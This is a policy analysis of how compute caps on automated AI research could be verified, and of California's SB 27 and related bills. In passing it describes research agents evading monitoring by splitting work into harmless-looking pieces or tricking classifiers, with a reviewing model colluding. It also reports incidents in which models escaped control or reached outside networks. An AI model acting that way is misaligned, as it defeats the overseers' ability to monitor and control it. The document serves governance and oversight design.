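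Methods that look only for a giant training run would miss most of what the cap covers. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that this includes generating synthetic data, which one model writes so that another can learn from it. A power meter could correctly classify this work as inference without showing whether it was research.

Advisers to the United Nations (2025) make the more optimistic claim that the split between training and inference can be verified now or soon. But Cankaya expects totals for each to be too coarse to catch secret AI development. The split is also the wrong one for a cap on compute for automated research, because research agents use inference. Even for training, the distinction is becoming less clear, since reinforcement learning includes inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that it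 may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

The table compares what the methods can tell a verifier about automated research.

| Method | Readiness | Large training run | Small experiments | Research agents or customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Tested on single chips, simulated for data centres | Can often detect it | Mostly misses them | Can't tell |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Possible with existing equipment | Can prevent it | No effect | Can't tell |
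| Hashed traffic and re-running | Parts tested, pilot under way | Can check a sample | Can check declared ones | Can check the source and content of requests |
| Signed chip reports | Commercial service for inference | Could identify the code | Could identify the code | Can identify the model but not its task |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Tested on limited jobs | Too slow to cover every step | Can prove declared ones, slowly | Can't tell without other evidence |
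| Guarantee processor | Early design | Could limit it | Could count them | Would need a label for each job |

Hashed traffic with re-running is the most useful of these for a compute cap, because a customer's request has to enter the data centre and the answer has to leave. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and the verifier confirms that its customer traffic needs 60,000 of them. The verifier then knows, without reading any research, that at most 40% of the compute is left for research, safety work, idle time and everything else inside the company.

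The calculation depends on how many chips the customers need. If an efficient system could serve them with 45,000 chips, the company could claim 60,000 and use the other 15,000 for hidden research. Baker and colleagues list determining the best achievable efficiency for a given job as an open research problem. The company might also send research requests through a friendly customer to make them look external.

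To find such requests, the verifier has to know their content. Scher considers automated review the best way to monitor declared companies. One AI system would read all the code and another would classify the prompts, tool use and outputs of every model. They would report only possible violations, such as a new training method, and call in a person when needed. AI companies already use similar classifiers to detect misuse. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to extend these classifiers to AI research, but much harder to prove to outsiders that they had covered everything.

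The reviewers could also be wrong. A research agent could split its work into harmless-looking pieces or trick the classifier, and a reviewing model might help it. Cankaya's plan offers some protection because the hashed records remain available, so a verifier could re-examine old work with better software.

Scher suggests another check, which relies on companies needing large training runs. Inspectors would review the code of every large run for methods they didn't already know. Under a cap, they could ask the company which logged experiments led to each new method. If the company couldn't point to any, it may have done the research on hidden chips, or bought or stolen the idea. A person would have to judge which explanation was most plausible, just as experts have to decide whether a borderline job counts as capabilities R&D.

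### Domestic regulators and rival states

A domestic regulator can avoid many of these problems. It can demand records, question staff, send inspectors and fine a company that lies. It can probably also trust chips from an American manufacturer enough to accept the reports the chips sign. As a precedent for permanent inspectors, Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. For a domestic cap, technical methods would mainly reduce how many people need to see a company's secrets and catch errors that embedded auditors might miss.

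Rival states can't rely on any of this. Each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying, and neither would accept a signature from a chip that the other might have altered. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing traces of chemicals in the silicon, without adding any parts, which is extremely hard to detect. Cankaya therefore recommends against relying on complex chips that both countries would have to trust. Instead, each country would bring its own computer to the closed facility to check the same data, and a result would leave only if the two computers' outputs matched. Harack and colleagues similarly propose a neutral data centre that the countries build and guard together.

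Harack and colleagues judge that countries couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both on-chip features and outside devices until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies are available sooner, but how well they would work is uncertain.

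Even perfect monitoring of known data centres would miss hidden ones, which Scher calls the hardest challenge. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. Chip records help, but they are also incomplete. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them, and had identified the facilities for only 15%.

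How much a hidden site matters depends on the size of the cap. If a country's largest developer has a million H100-equivalents under a 15% cap, it can use up to 150,000 of them for capabilities R&D. A secret site with 10,000 more would add about 7%, which would make research about 3% faster by the square-root rule from the earlier projections. Ten such sites would make it about 29% faster. One site just below the satellite limit is therefore tolerable, but a network of them isn't.

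Verification can deter cheating without catching every violation, because finding one clear violation is enough to expose a country that wants to appear compliant. But a check can also fail because of a software error or a stray particle that changes a bit in memory. Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn how often compliant sites fail checks, and agreeing in advance on how much more each side must disclose after a failure. Without such a procedure, a cheater could blame every failed check on the equipment, or one faulty server could end the agreement.

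## Bills and voluntary commitments: limits tried in law and practice

Under California's SB 27, companies would report their own compute figures without waiting for this equipment, and outside evaluators would check the figures later. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on December 7, 2026. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The legislature has not yet considered it.

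### What SB 27 would limit

The limits apply to any "very large frontier developer". Lifland and colleagues describe this as a company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D over the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), but he didn't name them.

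Two limits would start on April 1, 2027. The first caps the percentage of compute a company could use for frontier AI R&D, which includes training, experiments and research agents. The second is a deployment lag that runs from the last change to a model's weights. During the lag, a company could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. It couldn't use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve frontier architectures or training methods. Further training would restart the lag, so a company that kept training would probably freeze a copy for its researchers to use later.

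The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the lag, and its effect depends heavily on both. The formula that gave a nine-month delay in progress for a 15% cap gives a delay of about five months for a 30% cap and less than two months for a 50% cap.

From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response, could also slow AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads these powers as potentially including absolute limits on how far capabilities advance. Focal News reports that Cal OES would review and adjust the cap and the lag every quarter.

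Quarterly changes would let Cal OES lower the percentage as companies grow. To hold research compute constant while total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have to cut the percentage by about a fifth each quarter. That schedule may be hard to keep, since Data Governance Signal says any such step would require regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options.

### When verification would begin

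The bill would require companies to publish "frontier visibility reports" that show how they divide their compute, what their frontier models can do, and what employee surveys find about how much AI speeds up their work. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes the compute reports as monthly and subject to independent verification. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised the Secure AI Project on the bill, read it as requiring that verification only from October 1, 2028. The two descriptions are compatible because reporting can start well before verification is required.

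| Date | What would happen under SB 27 |
|---|---|
| April 1, 2027 | The compute cap and deployment lag take effect |
| July 2027 | Cal OES gains its further powers |
| October 1, 2028 | Independent verification of the reports becomes mandatory, by Lifland and colleagues' reading |

The state would therefore rely on unaudited figures for the first 18 months. Lifland and colleagues add that the regulator would have no power to audit companies itself during that time. If a company reported 20% of its compute as frontier R&D but used 30%, its research would run about 22% faster than the cap was meant to allow, by the square-root rule. In 18 months, it would do about 22 months of research at the capped pace.

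A companion bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act (AB 1), could help close this gap. It would put state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers, strengthen whistleblower protections, and let Cal OES order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. AB 1 has no compute cap of its own, but if lawmakers passed both bills and gave the evaluators access to workload logs, they could start checking compute figures well before October 2028.

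### The 10^25 exemption

SB 27's definition of a frontier model excludes any model trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. Lifland and colleagues consider this exemption one of the bill's two main problems, because a company could do its AI research with new models just below that threshold.

Exempting small models weakens a long lag more than a short one. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, a new model trained with just under 10^25 operations matches one that took about 1.6×10^25 three months ago, or 3.8×10^25 nine months ago. A company under a nine-month lag might get better research agents by training a small new model than by waiting to use a much larger one. Under a three-month lag, the exempt model would beat only older models that were barely above the threshold. Many current models may be close to the threshold, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 releases with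 fewer than 10^26 operations.

Companies might be able to avoid the compute cap in the same way. If the definition of "frontier AI R&D" excluded work with exempt models, a company could run unlimited small experiments, which produce many of the ideas later used in large models. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

David Sacks, a technology investor, made the opposite complaint in October about a federal safety bill, written by Anthropic, that also treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Both complaints are reasonable, because cheaper computing will bring more small companies above the threshold and better methods let the largest companies do more below it.

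The $1 billion spending test in SB 27 addresses much of Sacks' complaint, because few startups spend that much on research. But as Lifland and colleagues read it, only spending on models above 10^25 operations counts. A company that put $2.2 billion of a $3 billion research budget into smaller models would have only $0.8 billion that counts, so it would be exempt from both limits, even for its largest models. Counting all AI R&D spending would prevent this and still exempt most startups.

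### Choosing a favourable count

SB 27 measures compute in operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to count operations and assign chips to jobs in whatever way gives the lowest research share. A company with many types of chip would have the most ways to do this.

The choice of what to count can matter even when all the chips are identical. Suppose a company uses 40,000 chips for research and 60,000 to serve customers. The research chips reach 40% of their peak speed, while the chips serving customers reach only 10% because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If the company counts the operations its chips could have performed, research takes 40% of the total. If it counts the operations they did perform, research takes 73%. Under a 45% cap, the company would comply by the first method but not by the second.

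Both methods are honest, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would approve either one. The state would have to choose one method for every company before the cap starts, and chip-hours with a fixed conversion table would be simplest.

### Research by smaller companies

SB 27 would not cover a startup that has never trained a model above 10^25 operations, however much it spent, so the startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research from the day of its release. Lifland and colleagues mainly worry that the results would reach the large developer.

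The developer could license the startup's methods, buy the company or hire its staff. None of these would look like secret research, and a startup might sincerely plan to be bought from the beginning. Lawmakers could require developers to apply the waiting period to customers who do frontier AI research, but developers would then have to monitor those customers' work. A narrower rule could count the compute used to produce any research result that a covered company acquires. This would leave less room for planned outsourcing but would not cover ideas that spread through conversation or publication.

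### Penalties and the April start

Only the attorney general could enforce SB 27, by asking a court to order a company to comply and by seeking fines. The maximum fine for each violation would be $1 million a day or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. It includes no criminal penalties.

A fine of $1 million a day would hardly deter the largest companies, since Anthropic spends more than $100 million a day on compute and infrastructure alone. The revenue percentage could make the fine far more serious. At a rate of 0.1%, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would owe $50 million per violation per day.

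The start date may be harder to fix than the fine. California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). An earlier start generally requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or another route such as the state budget or emergency powers. The new session begins in earnest on January 4, less than three months before April 1. If the bill passed by an ordinary majority in 2027, the cap would probably start in January 2028.

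By then, the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 might already exist. They would still like the bill to pass, because a late cap could slow progress after that point, but their other main concern is "too little slowdown, too late".

The bill also needs the governor's signature. In 2024, both chambers passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom has since become more receptive. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on independent verification, embedded auditors and shutdown switches. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will decide on any bill that passes in 2027.

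### Supporters and critics

Becker argues that competition between AI companies is "eclipsing safety checks", and says his discussions with them showed how frightened they are of the risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case beside Becker at the bill's launch. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Adler thinks companies skip basic safety practices because nobody has the time and none of them will risk falling behind. This is a good argument for a shared limit in particular, because a company that slowed down under SB 27 would know its largest American rivals had to do the same.

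In November, Bonta's office sued OpenAI over the July break-out, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests. Focal News also reports that OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks.

As of December 9, no large AI company or industry group appears to have taken a public position on SB 27, though some of their employees have. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's Jason Wolfe supports both SB 27 and AB 1 based on what he has heard, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support them. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, likes AB 1 but has mixed feelings about SB 27, partly because he worries about caps set as a fraction of compute.

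A cap on the percentage of a company's chips used for research can slow a company with fewer customers more than its rival, even if its research is no more dangerous. Suppose two companies each use 50,000 chips for research, but one uses another 200,000 to serve customers and the other uses only another 50,000. Under a 20% cap, the first company could keep all its research chips, while the second would have to cut down to 20,000.

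This example also partly supports the complaint that safety rules protect large companies from competition, because among the companies under the cap, the one with the biggest customer business would gain. Mowshowitz rejects the complaint on the grounds that the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier companies and so put them at a disadvantage. That seems right for competition between large companies and startups.

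Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but says he wouldn't have endorsed such a bill a year ago, because he would have feared poor or overly aggressive implementation. He now considers that risk worth taking because he thinks recursive self-improvement may be near. Forecasters disagree about whether bottlenecks will cause AI research to plateau, and someone who expects a plateau has much less reason to accept the risk.

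Microsoft has come close to endorsing some legal limits, though not SB 27 itself, and it could still oppose a limit set at a particular percentage. Newsweek reports that the company published a white paper calling for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated safeguards on autonomous AI R&D. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027.

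KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a stricter package, also introduced on December 7, that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans. A moratorium would avoid the argument over percentages, but officials would still have to decide what counts as self-improvement. The proposed moratorium might also make SB 27 look moderate, which could help the cap pass.

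### What companies have accepted voluntarily

No company appears to have accepted a cap on its research compute or its tokens as of December 2026. Anthropic has made the most relevant commitments, its 14-day waiting period and a six-week delay to pretraining, but both limit time rather than compute. In his November essay on pacing, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's.

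A 14-day wait is useful for testing but probably does little to slow research. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would cause a 126-day delay. If the delay shrinks in proportion, a 14-day wait would cause a delay of about a month.

The six-week pretraining delay may also slow progress by less than six weeks, because a company can use the waiting chips for experiments or reinforcement learning and then start the large run with better methods. OpenAI's researchers made similar use of the chips that the August restrictions freed from Astra. For a delay to reduce a company's total research, the company would also have to limit this replacement work, which in effect means accepting a compute cap.

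The short commitments are still useful because they let Anthropic find practical problems, such as deciding when a model counts as new, before a law requires every company to solve them. They also make it harder for other companies to argue that a waiting period is impossible. But Anthropic can withdraw them if a competitor gets ahead, and a longer wait would put it at a greater disadvantage.

President Trump has also preferred voluntary promises. On October 1, he hosted AI executives at the White House and said that all of them had made a "morally binding" agreement on AI safety, according to *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026). A moral commitment carries no fine and gives rivals no way to check one another's chips. It could help build support for a binding rule, but companies may also cite it as a reason not to pass one.

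### Would a cap hand China the lead?

A Californian cap wouldn't bind companies in China. If a cap delayed the leading American company by nine months, a Chinese developer less than nine months behind would reach the same milestone first, and might be less careful. This is probably the most serious objection to a domestic cap, since slowing down has no benefit if someone else does the same dangerous work on the original schedule.

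The size of the problem depends on how much research compute each side has. An American company that cuts capabilities R&D from 66% to 15% of its compute keeps about 23% of its research chips. Suppose a Chinese rival has a tenth as many research chips as the American company had before the cut. By the square-root rule, the rival's research would still be about a third slower than the capped company's if its methods were equally good. If the rival had a third as many, its research would be about 21% faster. A tight cap is therefore much easier to defend while American companies have several times as much compute as any Chinese competitor.

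Slowing American companies might also slow Chinese ones, because developers learn from each other's published methods and from using each other's models. The United States also wouldn't give up every kind of lead, because a cap on R&D leaves American companies free to sell their existing models and spread the economic benefits. Becker replied, according to Newsweek, that the United States won't win the race by building a system it can't understand or control. Only people who think loss of control is a real danger will find that persuasive, but a cap is meant to satisfy those people.

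Officials could also loosen the cap if China caught up. SB 27's quarterly reviews would allow this, though a state emergency agency is poorly equipped to judge what Chinese companies are doing in secret. The federal government has intelligence agencies for that and could negotiate with China, as Amodei's plan eventually requires. The China objection is therefore a better argument for a short or adjustable cap, and for a federal cap over a state one, than for no cap.

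### Federal bills and preemption

Congress could override SB 27 before it slowed anything. Newsweek describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block state and local laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years after enactment. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, SB 27's limits could be unenforceable until mid-2030. The Justice Department also has a task force that challenges state AI laws, and Moses lists California's among its targets, so a lawsuit could delay a cap even if Congress did nothing.

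Supporters of state action reply that the threat is still only a draft that nobody has formally introduced, while automated research is already speeding up. Congress has also been slow. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bonta says he is "not holding [his] breath" for Congress to pass a law like SB 27. Even if Congress later overrode a state cap, preparing for it could still be useful, because companies would already have built the logs that a federal cap would need.

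Some federal proposals would go further than California's. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a September bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass in the outgoing Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

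The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is closer to a pacing law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, explains that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Unlike a compute cap, a limit on capabilities would still hold if a company found more efficient methods, but officials would need a better measure of capability growth than the existing indexes.

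Transformer also notes that the SAFE AI Act wouldn't override stronger state laws, so it could operate alongside SB 27. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, they would start in autumn 2028, around when Lifland and colleagues expect SB 27's independent verification to become mandatory.
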